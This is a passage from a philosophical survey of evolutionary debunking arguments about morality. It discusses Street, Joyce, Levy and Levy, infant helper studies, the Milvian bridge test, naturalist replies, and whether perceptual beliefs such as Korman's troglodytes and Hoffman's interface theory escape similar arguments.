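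Debunkers most need to know whether people inherit these values or learn them, and the survey cannot settle this. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a mixture of instincts, intuitions, inventions and institutions. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom complains that they make no specific claims about what is innate, so he cannot tell what would refute their theory. A society that praised theft and betrayal would have trouble lasting, whether its members inherited their values or learned them. Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, add that intelligent people who face the same problem often hit on the same solution. For example, we don't need natural selection to explain why people everywhere might cover their heads in the sun.

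Much of the agreement is also about broad approval, so societies can still disagree about priorities. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group while others put group before family, and that some demanded revenge while others suppressed it to keep the peace. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found something similar in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but their strength varied a good deal.

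### Infants and other primates

Infants might show moral tendencies before anyone has had much chance to teach them. In 2007 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who had helped another up a hill to one who had hindered it. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months. Sixteen reached for the helper, as expected if they chose at random. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) organised a much larger attempt, in which dozens of laboratories tested hundreds of infants and also failed to reproduce the preference.

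Hamlin's group has since found the preference again with a different story. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, had 24 infants watch puppet shows at home over a video call. A bear kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared side by side for thirty seconds, 22 of the 24 infants looked longer at the helper. On average, infants looked at the helper for about 10 seconds and the other rabbit for 6.6. In another experiment, one rabbit acted out of character on the last of its five turns. Infants still favoured the more helpful rabbit in one analysis but not in others, and they showed no preference when the out-of-character act came first. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found an overall preference for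 helpers even with the failed replications included.

Infants may well prefer helpers, but the preference easily disappears when the story or the method changes. An eleven-month-old has also had time to learn that people who give things back are good to have around. An infant who looks longer at a rabbit is not thereby judging that it ought to have returned the ball. This distinction matters more for Joyce, whose theory concerns beliefs about obligation, than for Street, whose theory requires only nonverbal tendencies to be drawn towards some things and away from others.

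The evidence from primates raises the same difficulty. Street points out that chimpanzees help those who have shared food with them, groomed them or supported them in the group's hierarchy, and Curry and colleagues cite experiments in which primates reacted badly to unequal treatment. Observers can see a chimpanzee return a favour, but the claim that it experiences the favour as calling for a return is their interpretation. Street grants that such claims need more precision and thorough testing. Bloom notes that rats and dogs also cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong, so the demands of cooperation alone cannot explain why humans have one.

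### Objections to the evolutionary hypotheses

Levy and Levy think the evidence counts against both Street and Joyce. Joyce holds that a sense of obligation evolved to protect cooperation from short-term temptation. They reply that temptation is just as dangerous outside cooperation. Someone who feels too lazy to store food in autumn may starve in winter, so Joyce's reasoning suggests that selection would also have given us firm beliefs about what is prudent, and even about when falling temperatures are reason to expect bad weather. Joyce wants to cast doubt only on moral beliefs, but his hypothesis gives no clear reason to exempt these other beliefs.

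Joyce also relies on the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children of about three distinguish moral rules from conventions. For example, they think that hitting is wrong whatever a teacher says, but that a rule about clothing depends on the teacher's authority. If all children drew this distinction at about the same age, that would be some evidence of an inherited moral sense. But Levy and Levy report that later studies found the distinction appearing much later, in some cases in the late teens, and found people in different cultures drawing it in different places. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described unusual but private sexual acts to Brazilians, who tended to call them immoral, and to Americans, who tended to call them merely unconventional. In other experiments, people judged whipping, and even slavery, partly by whether an authority had allowed it. Many rules that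 people treat as moral also have little to do with cooperation, which is a problem for the view that the moral sense evolved to protect cooperation.

Levy and Levy's remaining objection to Joyce, which is based on brain imaging, is weaker. In one experiment, volunteers read about acts that were harmful, dishonest or disgusting, and researchers found no brain area that was active in all judgements of moral wrongness and only in those. As Levy and Levy acknowledge, selection might have built a moral sense by putting existing mechanisms to a new use, which would not require such an area.

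Levy and Levy argue, against Street, that culture explains the content of our morality better than genes do. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and gay rights have changed enormously within a few centuries, far too quickly for natural selection to be the cause. Levy and Levy also suspect that Street chose her examples to suit her hypothesis. Many people think that eating meat is wrong, that racism is deplorable and that we should safeguard the interests of future generations, and it is hard to see how such beliefs helped anyone to reproduce. Some beliefs that would have helped, such as that contraception is forbidden or that a man may kill his stepchildren, are far from universal.

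They also question the biological models that Street appeals to. Hamilton's rule does not always favour helping relatives, and for some costs and benefits it predicts conflict even between parents and children. Models of reciprocal altruism usually describe two individuals who differ only in their strategies, while moral rules often concern many people of unequal rank. Above all, the models explain only behaviour. An animal can return favours without having any beliefs about them, so even a successful model would not explain why people have moral beliefs.

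Levy and Levy also do not find the universal values that Street describes. Nearly every society prohibits incest, but societies differ over which relatives the prohibition covers. Nearly every society restricts harming others, but some permit harm to outsiders, and others permit harm to women or disabled people within the group. Researchers have also found large differences across societies in what people offer and accept in games where one player offers another a share of some money.

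This does not contradict the results of Curry and colleagues, since people may approve of reciprocity everywhere and disagree about what it requires. It need not refute Street either. She has to claim only that different basic tendencies would have led to different considered judgements, which is compatible with rapid moral change. Someone who comes to oppose slavery may be extending to strangers a sympathy that her ancestors evolved to feel for their relatives, and a species without that sympathy might never have come to oppose it. But Levy and Levy are right that Street needs evidence that such tendencies exist and that people inherit them, and lists of common opinions do not provide it.

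Debunkers may reply, as Kahane does, that they do not need any particular evolutionary account. Levy and Levy object that debunkers who offer only a possible explanation lose their advantage over the old-fashioned sceptic. Such debunkers no longer resemble the optometrist in Vavova's example, who had run tests.

The debunker could appeal instead to cultural evolution, in which ideas spread and change as people copy one another. Levy and Levy doubt that this would help, because the truth may affect which ideas spread. People who learn well may gain influence and pass on what they have learnt, and this is partly how science and technology advance. But people also adopt opinions because powerful people hold them, so a realist would need to show that learning has mattered more than power in the history of morality.

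### Could our values easily have been different?

Michael Ruse argued in 1986 that if there were an objective morality, we might have evolved to miss it, and to think that we should love our neighbours when we should hate them. He gives the example of termites, which have to eat one another's faeces because they lose parasites essential to digestion when they moult. He thinks that if our ancestors had lived like that, our highest ethical imperatives would have been very strange. A belief that could easily have been false in this way is not safe, and many philosophers think that knowledge requires safety. Hopster (2018) examines Ruse's argument alongside Street's in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*.

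The biologist Jeffrey Schloss doubts that a termite could have ethical imperatives. He thinks a creature needs a combination of features to make moral judgements, including great intelligence, a long life, helpless infants, lasting pair bonds and even walking on two legs. Walking on two legs altered the pelvis and made infants more dependent on their parents. A species with all of these features would live much as we do and would probably have similar values, so Ruse's moral termites may be biologically impossible.

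Only one species has clearly evolved moral judgement, which Hopster takes to suggest that moral judgement does not evolve easily. But we cannot tell from a single case which of our features were necessary for it and which merely accompanied them. Bonobos, our close relatives, are intelligent, social and slow to mature, and they have sex with many partners in all sorts of circumstances. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like them, we would have seen such behaviour as called for. Schloss can answer that bonobos don't make moral judgements, but he would still need to explain why a bonobo-like species could never have come to make them.

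Game theory suggests that some of our values were much more likely to evolve than others. Curry and colleagues describe three ways in which animals can settle a conflict over food or territory without a ruinous fight. The weaker can give way to the stronger, the two can divide the resource, or whoever had it first can keep it. Any social species has to find some such solution, but that need does not determine how much weight to give rank, equality and possession when they conflict. So any species with moral judgements would probably value some forms of cooperation, but it is much less certain that it would rank them as we do. Much moral argument concerns ranking, such as how far we may favour our own children over strangers, so on this view the least secure beliefs include many that people care most about.

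Showing that our values had to evolve would not answer Street's argument against realism, however. Hopster points out that the argument does not assume evolution could have given us other values. The more tightly biology constrained our values, the better evolution explains them, and the realist still has to explain why they match a truth independent of us, since values can be inevitable without being true.

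### Did reasoning produce our moral views?

Hopster describes realists, such as William FitzPatrick, who accept that selection gave us strong feelings about children and cheats but deny that it explains most of our considered moral beliefs. They point to beliefs that have become widespread only recently, such as that every human being deserves respect whatever group they belong to, or that animals matter morally. FitzPatrick thinks selection gave us general intellectual and emotional capacities, which people used to reason their way to moral truths that were of no use to our ancestors. On this view, Darwin's moralising bees would have reasoned badly.

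Realists can then assess our moral beliefs case by case. Selection may have had little to do with our concern for future generations. It probably shaped the belief that pain is generally bad, though that belief may still be true. It probably also shaped racial prejudice, which has led people away from the truth. Hopster notes that realists still have to show that tracking the truth explains beliefs like the one about pain better than the adaptive link account does.

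Street considers this objection through her image of a boat drifting towards Bermuda. A sailor with a compass can correct for wind and tide, and perhaps reflection corrects our values in the same way. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values greatly, but she denies that it resembles a compass, which works independently of the wind. When we reflect on whether we may treat outsiders worse, we rely on other evaluative judgements, such as that suffering matters whoever feels it. If selection distorted the whole stock of judgements we began with, we are testing unreliable judgements against other unreliable ones, which Street compares to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

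Reflection also uses ordinary facts, and new facts can change people's moral views. Someone may stop eating lobster after learning that lobsters probably feel pain, but only because she already cared about pain. If that concern is mistaken, better information will merely help her apply it more consistently.

Street's answer is convincing only if selection distorted nearly all the judgements we started with. If some of them were sound, we might gradually use them to correct the others through reflection. Street assumes at this stage of her argument that selection and moral truth are unrelated, so she is entitled to say that few if any of our starting judgements were sound. A realist who rejects that assumption must explain how some of those judgements came to be true.

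### Moral knowledge as a by-product

Humans can do astrophysics even though understanding the stars did not help their ancestors have more children. They evolved more general abilities that turned out to be useful for it. Perhaps moral knowledge is a similar by-product.

Street asks the realist to name the general ability and to say whether its evolution had any connection with moral truth. If it had none, an ability selected for unrelated reasons happened to produce one that detects exactly the truths the realist believes in. Evolution does produce by-products, but she thinks that recognising independent moral truths would take a specialised and complicated capacity, and that such capacities do not arise by accident, just as it would be absurd to claim that the human eye was a side effect of selection for something else. If there was a connection, the general ability must already have included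 some basic grasp of moral truth, which the later ability extended in the way that astrophysics extends a basic ability to understand our physical surroundings. The realist then has to explain how that basic grasp evolved, and the only explanation left is that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, which she has already rejected.

FitzPatrick would reject the comparison with the eye because it assumes that recognising moral truths takes a capacity made for the purpose. Astrophysicists have no special capacity for studying stars. They use the same reasoning as everybody else, and he thinks that moral thinkers do too. This is a fair point about reasoning, but astrophysicists also reason from observations, and we can explain why our ability to observe things is fairly accurate. A realist who relies on general reasoning has to say what it starts from in ethics. If it starts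 from our evolved feelings, Street can repeat her objection to reflection. If it starts from moral truths that anyone can see by thinking clearly, the realist needs some other explanation of how we came to see them.

### From evolution to history

Realists who say that people discovered moral truths by reasoning are making a historical claim, and Hopster advises debunkers to challenge it as one. Debunkers can accept that evolution does not explain why people came to condemn slavery, and look for the best historical explanation instead. If that explanation does not need to include an independent moral truth, the realist's account faces the same problem as the tracking account did in biology.

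Hopster sketches such an explanation of inclusive values. Darwin thought that as small tribes joined into larger communities, people learnt to extend their sympathy to members of their nation whom they had never met, and that only an artificial barrier then stopped them from extending it to everyone. A debunker can add that our ancestors evolved to feel empathy, that growing contact and changing customs widened its scope, and that people who argue about morality generally expect one another to be impartial. None of this requires anyone to have noticed that all people deserve equal respect. Hopster also thinks this explanation fits the slowness of the change better than the idea that people grasped a truth does.

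The slowness is weak evidence, because people also took thousands of years to discover many ordinary truths about nature. Hopster allows that realists may say moral facts are just as hard to find, and he accepts that the question needs detailed study of particular changes, which his sketch does not attempt. Even good historical evidence might be hard to interpret. Suppose a historian showed that many people turned against slavery after reading what enslaved people had endured. A realist could say that these readers had come to see that slavery was wrong. A debunker could say that they already cared about suffering and had learnt an ordinary fact, namely how much of it slavery caused.

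## Why should beliefs about fires and predators escape the argument?

Philosophers in this debate dispute how much of our morality natural selection produced, but they agree that it produced our eyes and ears. It favoured good eyesight because animals that saw well left more descendants. So if a moral belief loses its justification because selection favoured it for its usefulness, the belief that there is a leopard in the grass seems to lose its justification too. Street answers that both beliefs were useful, but only the belief about the leopard was useful because it was true.

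### What the explanation has to mention

Street gives most of her answer in a footnote. The best explanation of why judgements about predators were useful to our ancestors has to include the fact that there were predators around, and that an animal aware of them was less likely to be eaten. The tracking account is therefore the better explanation of our judgements about fires, predators and cliffs, and learning where these judgements came from gives us no reason to distrust them. By contrast, the adaptive link account can explain why it was useful for our ancestors to judge that they ought to look after their children without assuming that they really ought to have done so.

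To be exempt, each class of beliefs needs its own explanation of how facts of that kind made a difference to the creatures that noticed them. A general rule that knowing the truth is useful won't do, because many truths were not worth the energy of detecting, as her example of very low-frequency radio waves showed. Beliefs about atoms will need a less direct explanation than beliefs about leopards, and beliefs about numbers are a harder case, since numbers pose no physical danger.

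Street holds that factual and evaluative judgements do different jobs, and this distinction can apply within a single thought. When someone thinks that she ought to help Maria because Maria helped her, an explanation of why such thoughts were useful has to mention Maria's help but not a duty of gratitude. It may be hard to separate detecting heat from pulling back the hand in a reflex, but the separation is clear in human judgement, because two people can agree about everything Maria did and disagree about whether it calls for anything in return.

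The same division explains why Street trusts reflection about facts more than reflection about values. Scientists also test their beliefs against other beliefs, so one might suspect that they, too, are using unreliable beliefs to correct unreliable beliefs. Street replies that the factual beliefs people started from need not have been mostly mistaken, because selection would have favoured accurate ones, which aided survival and reproduction.

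### A waterhole and a nest

In an invented example, animals drink at a waterhole where a predator lies in wait on 10% of visits, and an animal that fails to flee from it dies half the time. One animal flees exactly when the predator is there, so it is certain to survive 20 visits. Another flees just as often, but at random. Its chance of dying on each visit is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, so its chance of surviving 20 visits is 0.955²⁰, or about 0.40. The animals differ only in whether their fleeing coincides with the predator's presence. If there were no predators, both would survive every visit, and the first animal's accuracy would give it no advantage.

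In a moral example, parents have ten offspring each. Those who judge that they ought to feed their young feed 90% of them, and the others feed 50%. Young survive with probability 0.8 if fed and 0.2 if not. The parents who make the judgement can expect 9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 7.4 survivors, and the others 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.0. These numbers would be the same if there were no duty to feed one's young and the parents who believed in one were mistaken, because food would still nourish and those parents would still provide more of it.

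The advantage of feeding one's young depends on many facts. It would disappear if parents mistook stones for their young, or if food did the young no good. But these are all matters of factual judgement.

A realist can object that it is easy to imagine a waterhole without predators, but much harder to imagine parents who have no duty to help their young when the young will starve without them. Most realists think such parents are impossible, because they hold that the ordinary facts of a situation determine what anyone ought to do in it. The debunker can reply that she is asking which facts explain the parents' success, and that the duty doesn't help explain it even if the duty could not have been absent. But this reply assumes that the duty is something more than the facts about food and survival, which some realists deny.

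### The Milvian bridge

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, turn a contrast like Street's into a general test. They name it after the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which, according to tradition, Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. A Milvian bridge is an argument that links the truth of beliefs to success, here reproductive success. A kind of belief passes the test if the corresponding facts are related to the beliefs' evolutionary success "in such a way that it is reasonable to accept and act on" them.

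Some philosophers and psychologists think that no beliefs could escape the argument, because selection favours beliefs that increase fitness, whether or not they are true. Wilkins and Griffiths reply, much as Koon does, that this treats an end and a means to it as competing explanations. Some frogs signal to one another by raising a hind leg and spreading their toes. A biologist can ask whether selection favoured this signal because its silence hides the frog from predators or because other frogs can see it where noise drowns out a call. Leg-waving has evolved several times in species that live beside loud, fast streams, so noise was probably the reason. But it would make no sense to ask whether selection favoured leg-waving because it worked in noise or because it increased fitness, since it increased fitness by working in noise. Forming true beliefs can likewise be a way of increasing fitness.

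Wilkins and Griffiths also argue that thinking must have brought some benefit. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and selection would have eliminated an organ that used so much energy for no benefit. They find it hard to see what the basic benefit could be other than accurate beliefs about the world, since an animal's actions usually succeed when its beliefs are true and fail when they are false. This supports a general link between truth and success, but does not establish one for every kind of belief. An evaluative judgement can contribute to success by prompting a useful action, provided that the animal's factual beliefs are accurate enough to guide that action.

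Everyday beliefs about bodies and their surroundings pass the test, and scientific beliefs pass indirectly. Natural selection did not favor an understanding of quantum mechanics, but scientists defend their methods with data and arguments that have to stand up to ordinary scrutiny, and the test supports our trust in that scrutiny. Religious beliefs fail because the leading evolutionary explanations of them don't include any claim about whether a god exists. One explanation is that religious commitment requires sacrifices and is therefore a convincing way to show loyalty to a community. Another is that it is a side effect of our readiness to suspect that someone caused whatever happens.

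Moral beliefs also fail if we understand them as realists do, because evolutionary explanations of morality don't appeal to any advantage from detecting independent moral facts. Wilkins and Griffiths add that antirealists don't need a bridge, since on their view moral beliefs don't have to match anything external to be true. Their conclusion about realism depends on the evolutionary explanations that biologists currently offer, so a realist could overturn it by finding a better explanation that relies on moral facts.

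### Tracking the truth badly

Wilkins and Griffiths accept that evolved creatures make mistakes. Accuracy takes energy that an animal could use to produce eggs or repair tissue, and an animal acting on poor evidence can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. They conclude that organisms track truth as well as possible when they "obtain as much relevant truth as they can afford" and make no more errors than necessary to obtain it.

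A creature could meet this standard and still be wrong most of the time when it believes a predator is present. Suppose there is a predator at a waterhole on 10 of every 100 visits. A nervous animal flees on all 10 of these visits, and also on 27 of the 90 when there is no predator. A calmer animal never flees without cause but misses one predator in five, so it makes only two mistakes in 100 visits. The calm animal has a one in a hundred chance of dying on each visit, and survives 20 visits with probability 0.82. The nervous animal always survives but misses some drinks. If missing a drink does little harm, selection will favour the nervous animal, although nearly three-quarters of its beliefs that a predator is present are false.

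The nervous animal's alarms satisfy Street's condition, since we cannot explain why they were useful without mentioning predators. They may even be the best alarms such an animal could have. But something can have a function and usually fail to perform it, as most sperm never fertilise an egg. The Milvian bridge concerns when it is reasonable to accept and act on a belief, and acting on a belief can be reasonable when accepting it is not. It is sensible for the animal to run, but a spectator who knew how often its alarms were false would not accept that there was a predator each time it ran.

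The fact that selection favoured detecting something does not by itself show that the resulting beliefs are mostly true, though many philosophers think they are. Vlerick and Broadbent (2015) quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who hold that survival is the only hard currency of selection but that "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances". Vlerick and Broadbent find this kind of defence convincing. McKay and Dennett do think that selection has probably favoured one kind of false belief directly, namely people's inflated opinions of themselves and their prospects. It is hard to explain these opinions as a side effect of detecting something true, since confidence can help people whether or not they deserve it.

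One response is that everyday beliefs don't need a justification from biology. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that he was more certain of having a body than of any argument against it. Someone who agrees can start from our knowledge of our hands and the trees around us, then use evolution to explain how we became so good at noticing such things. This avoids having to infer that our senses are reliable from the fact that they are useful. But then an evolutionary argument isn't what justifies perceptual beliefs, and a moral realist may ask why she can't likewise start from the wrongness of torture.

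### Moral facts among the natural facts

Value naturalists reply more directly that moral facts belong in the same category as facts about fires and predators. If the duty to feed one's young consists in some fact about what feeding does for them, we cannot remove the duty from the nest example without changing the figures.

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, explain how our ancestors could have benefited from noticing moral facts. People who live by cooperating choose their partners, and a good reputation attracts better ones. Often the most reliable way to have a good reputation is to deserve it, so people benefited from recognising and adopting the norms that sustain cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser identify moral truths with the rules in sets of norms that are close to the best a group could adopt, meaning that they would produce large gains from cooperation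 and share them out well enough to last. Whether a rule does this is a matter of fact. If sharing meat had done nothing to hold groups together, people who thought it right would not have gained in this way. On this view, then, an explanation of why people came to think it right has to mention a moral fact, just as an explanation of why they fear predators has to mention predators.

Sterelny and Fraser expect moral thought to track the facts poorly. Some norms serve only to coordinate people, as conventions about the meanings of words do, and others may mark who belongs to the group. Norms can serve either purpose without matching any independent fact. Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thought with traditional beliefs about the sky, which guided people's actions well enough even though they were seriously mistaken about what the people were seeing.

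Street would still ask how we know that these are the moral facts. A naturalist may think this asks too much. Our ancestors noticed water for millions of years without knowing that it was H₂O, and nobody distrusts their beliefs about rivers for that reason. The word "water" came to refer to whatever people were drinking. Perhaps "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property our moral attitudes respond to.

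Street considers a proposal of this kind and does not count it as realism. Suppose that our attitudes respond to a natural property N and that another community's respond to a different property M. We say that the good is N, and they say that it is M. On this proposal both statements are true, because the two communities use "good" for different things. But then no standard independent of everyone's attitudes makes one use of the word better than the other, and neither community can accuse the other of a mistake.

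In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses a 2025 reply by Timothy Williamson. Williamson points out that two groups who are not disagreeing may both be stating truths that hold independently of their minds. Attitudes help to settle which property a word picks out, but not which things have that property. Clarke-Doane agrees but thinks this leaves the practical problem unsolved. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five in our sense of "ought", but not in another community's sense. The two communities still have to decide whether to kill him, and somebody who knew every fact about both properties would still have to decide which one to act on.

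Beliefs about danger already work roughly as the proposal describes. An owl is dangerous to a mouse and harmless to an elephant, so a mouse that believes owls are dangerous and an elephant that believes they are harmless can both be right. A naturalist who accepts that goodness works this way can put moral beliefs in the same class as beliefs about predators. She then has to allow that moralising lions could be right about what is good in their sense of the word, which is close to the consequence of Street's constructivism that realists find hard to accept. If she insists that the lions would be wrong, she again has to explain how our ancestors' attitudes came to settle on the right property.

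### Signals and the behaviour they guide

Street prefers the adaptive link account to the tracking account because it better explains our moral judgements. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga argues that the two accounts do not compete, and he illustrates this with animals that detect predators. Cockroaches and crickets have fine hairs on two short appendages at the rear of the abdomen. When the air around the hairs moves at a certain speed, which usually means that a predator is coming, a nerve cell connected to the hair fires and the insect runs the other way.

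Artiga describes this as a system with a sender, which produces a signal, and a receiver, which acts on it. A nerve cell that fired at the right moments would have saved no insects without a connection to their legs, and the legs would have been little use if the signals had been random. An explanation of how the system evolved must therefore mention both the accuracy of the signal and the usefulness of the behaviour. Artiga infers that Street sets an unfair standard when she complains that the tracking account cannot explain why grasping a moral truth was useful, because no tracking account could meet that standard on its own, even for perception. Showing that moral judgements led to useful behaviour also does not settle whether they were accurate.

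Artiga is right that a judgement can be both accurate and useful for the behaviour it produces. But we need the predator to explain why running was useful to the cockroach. Likewise, we need the young's hunger to explain why feeding them was useful, but the parents' factual judgement already detects that hunger. For the comparison to help a realist, the judgement "I ought to feed them" would have to signal some further fact that also helped make feeding useful. Artiga does not claim to have found such a fact. He aims to remove an objection, and he says that establishing the tracking account would require showing that there are moral facts.

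He also replies to Street's point about parsimony. Her argument begins by assuming that realism is true, he says, so she cannot count the addition of moral facts against it. If she drops the assumption, she is repeating an old objection to realism, and evolution adds nothing to it. He compares her to someone who argues that a world without angels is simpler than one with them, and then offers as a separate argument that it would be simpler if our beliefs about angels did not track any.

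This reply doesn't remove the difficulty that the tracking account needs moral facts to be causes. Someone who already believes in angels still needs evidence that they caused a good harvest. Artiga answers that if natural facts constitute moral facts, moral facts can share in the natural facts' effects. Many philosophers say the same about mental facts and the facts about the brain that constitute them. But this answer depends on naturalism, so it again faces Street's question about which natural facts constitute moral facts.

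### Praise and blame

Hofmann (2018), in *Evolution and Ethics*, distinguishes the evolutionary process, which took many generations, from the cognitive process by which a living person arrives at a moral belief. Whether the belief is justified depends on whether the cognitive process is reliable. To reach their conclusion, debunkers need a premise connecting the two processes, such as that a cognitive process is unreliable if selection shaped it for its contribution to fitness. Hofmann uses perception as a counterexample to this premise, because selection shaped our eyesight for its contribution to fitness and our eyesight is reliable.

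The counterexample refutes the claim that selection cannot give us true beliefs because it favours useful ones. But Street does not rely on that claim. She can explain why selection for usefulness gave us reliable eyesight, and she argues that no similar explanation is available for morality. Debunkers who only want to undercut moral beliefs do not need Hofmann's premise either, since they need not show that the process is unreliable.

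Hofmann therefore offers an explanation for the moral case. Suppose that Jones has an accident and that Kim ought to help him. If others in their group can generally tell what morality requires, they will praise Kim for helping and think badly of her if she walks past. Such reactions matter a great deal over a lifetime, so selection would favour people who recognised moral facts and acted on them. This answers Street's remark that nobody can run into a moral truth or get eaten by one, because other people's reactions supply the consequences. Hofmann's explanation requires only that people can detect moral facts reliably enough and act on them, not that those facts are objective or even cause anything.

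However, Kim gains by doing what her neighbours think is right, whether or not they are correct. In a group that praised men for killing their stepchildren, a man who saw that this was wrong and refused would have been worse off. Hofmann's account explains well why people came to track one another's moral opinions, which are ordinary facts about their surroundings and as useful to know as where a leopard is. But unless those opinions were already fairly accurate, the account doesn't explain how people came to track moral truth.

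Hofmann accepts that everything depends on this condition. He concludes that evolution adds no new problem for realists, who already had to explain how anyone has access to moral facts. But evolution makes that old problem harder in one respect. A realist might have taken widespread agreement that parents should care for their children as a sign that people everywhere had noticed the same moral fact. If selection gave people everywhere the same tendency to care for their children, we would expect them to agree about this even if there were no such fact.

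## Do perceptual beliefs really escape?

Street exempts beliefs about fires and predators because nobody can explain why those beliefs were useful without mentioning fires and predators. But an animal can survive by responding well to whatever would burn or eat it while being wrong about much else. Philosophers and psychologists have used this to question our beliefs about ordinary objects, most of what we perceive, and even everything we believe.

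### Dogs, trees and trogs

In *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, Korman imagines creatures he calls troglodytes. When a troglodyte looks at a dog and a tree, it sees the dog, the trunk and the branches. It thinks that the dog and the trunk make up a further object, which it calls a trog, but that the trunk and branches do not. Korman assumes, as most people would, that there are no trogs, so the troglodytes are wrong about which objects exist.

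This mistake does them no harm. They know that the branches are attached to the trunk and that the dog is not. If the dog is vicious, they run from it and ignore the tree, because only the furry part of a trog is dangerous. Similarly, the accurate animal at the waterhole would survive all 20 visits if it saw the predator and the rock beneath it as one object but fled whenever the part with teeth was there.

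Korman uses "reliable misrepresentation" for a representation that is strictly false but varies regularly with something that matters to the organism. Our vision may be a mild example, since we see the space in front of us as empty although it is full of air. The mistake is harmless because we can walk through air. Someone might reply that "empty" never meant "containing no gas", just as a refrigerator with shelves in it can be empty. Korman accepts this, but says he could make the same point with creatures who had a stricter idea of emptiness.

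We might be the ones who are mistaken about objects. Perhaps there are trogs and no trees, or perhaps there are only atoms "arranged treewise" that never make up a single thing. Seeing a tree fall towards us would be just as useful in either case, because something heavy would still be about to land where we are standing. Street is right that we have to mention something dangerous to explain why such perceptions were useful, but we do not have to add that the dangerous matter makes up an object of the kind we take it to be.

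Korman then compares two accounts of why our ancestors came to see trees and dogs. On the adaptive link account, dividing matter up this way helped them follow and predict the movements of matter that affected them. On the tracking account, it helped because matter really does divide into trees and dogs, whose movements they could then follow. He assesses both accounts by the three criteria that Street used for moral judgements.

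The adaptive link account is more parsimonious because the tracking account has to posit trees as well as the matter they are made of. Some metaphysicians deny that a whole is anything more than its parts. Korman replies that a theory still becomes less simple if it needs wholes to explain some things.

The adaptive link account is also clearer. Suppose we discovered that some of our ancestors were troglodytes, who saw a dog and a tree trunk as a single object, a "trog", and that they left fewer descendants. A likely explanation is that a dog and a trunk are harder to track as one object, since the dog keeps wandering off. That would be a fact about the troglodytes' brains, and it would hold whether or not there were any trogs. If there were trogs and no trees, it is hard to see how this would have given the troglodytes an advantage.

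Finally, the adaptive link account explains why we have the concept of a tree but not of a trog. Wood that stays together is worth tracking as a unit, but nobody with our way of life ever needed to track a dog and a trunk together. Street gave the same kind of explanation for why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

By these criteria, "there is a tree" does no better than "I ought to look after my children". One can reply that a tree just is some wood growing together in a certain way, so an explanation that includes the wood can't leave out the tree. Korman assumes that this is false. Moral naturalists similarly say that a duty just is some fact about what helps people, and Street asks how they know which facts to choose. Troglodytes could ask us the same question, since they would pick out different portions of matter as the real objects. Other metaphysicians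 hold that any portions of matter make up an object, however scattered they are. On that view trees and trogs both exist, and we and the troglodytes are wrong only in denying that the other's objects exist.

Korman still believes in objects such as trees. He thinks we may rely on perception without independent evidence that it is reliable, as long as we don't concede that the facts about objects play no part in explaining our beliefs about them. But he thinks philosophers have credited evolutionary theory with a defence of these beliefs that it does not provide.

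### The colour of ripe fruit

Colour is an easier case for the debunker, since many people who would never doubt that trees exist already doubt that colours are properties of surfaces. Korman suggests that we can probably explain colour vision by the advantage of spotting ripe fruit or young leaves, which reflect different wavelengths of light from their surroundings. This explanation requires the fruit and the light, but it doesn't require the red we experience to be a quality of the fruit's skin.

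If your experiences of red and green had always been the reverse of mine, we would both still pick the ripe berries and call them red. Selection could favour eyes that distinguished ripe berries from unripe ones, but any two contrasting experiences would have marked the difference equally well.

One can defend the belief that the berry is red by identifying redness with a way of reflecting light. But surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike to us, and an animal with different receptors would group surfaces differently and might find food just as well. Our eyes therefore help determine which surfaces count as red. Someone who accepts this can say that the berry really is red and that it is no accident that we think so, much as Street's constructivist says that breaking a bone really is bad for us. Korman notes that Alvin Goldman responded to cognitive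 science by treating objects, as well as colours, as partly dependent on us.

### Perception as a user interface

Troglodytes are at least right about where matter is, but the psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues doubt that we are right even about that. According to their interface theory of perception, selection shaped our senses to guide action rather than to show us the world. Mark et al. (2010), which Hoffman co-wrote, compares perceptions to the icons on a computer's desktop. An icon helps the user partly by hiding the machine's complexity, and its colour, shape and position do not usually resemble anything in the machine. In Hoffman's view, even space and time may be part of the interface.

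*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning with an imaginary frog. Its eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty, and it can distinguish only a few grades of salinity. An accurate frog would have sensations that followed the order of the scale from fresh to salty. A frog tuned to fitness would have one sensation for good water and another for water that is either too fresh or too salty. This second frog would choose better places to lay its eggs.

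In the simulations behind the theory, a program gives artificial agents random perceptual systems and lets them choose among resources with different payoffs. Agents that collect more leave more offspring, which inherit their perceptual systems with occasional mutations. After hundreds of generations, systems tuned to payoff had taken over and accurate ones had effectively died out. Accurate systems survived only if payoff rose or fell steadily with the amount of the resource, since ranking the resources by payoff then ranks them by amount too. Hoffman's group thinks such cases are rare, since a resource such as water can kill an animal when there is too much of it as well as too little.

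### What the theorem proves

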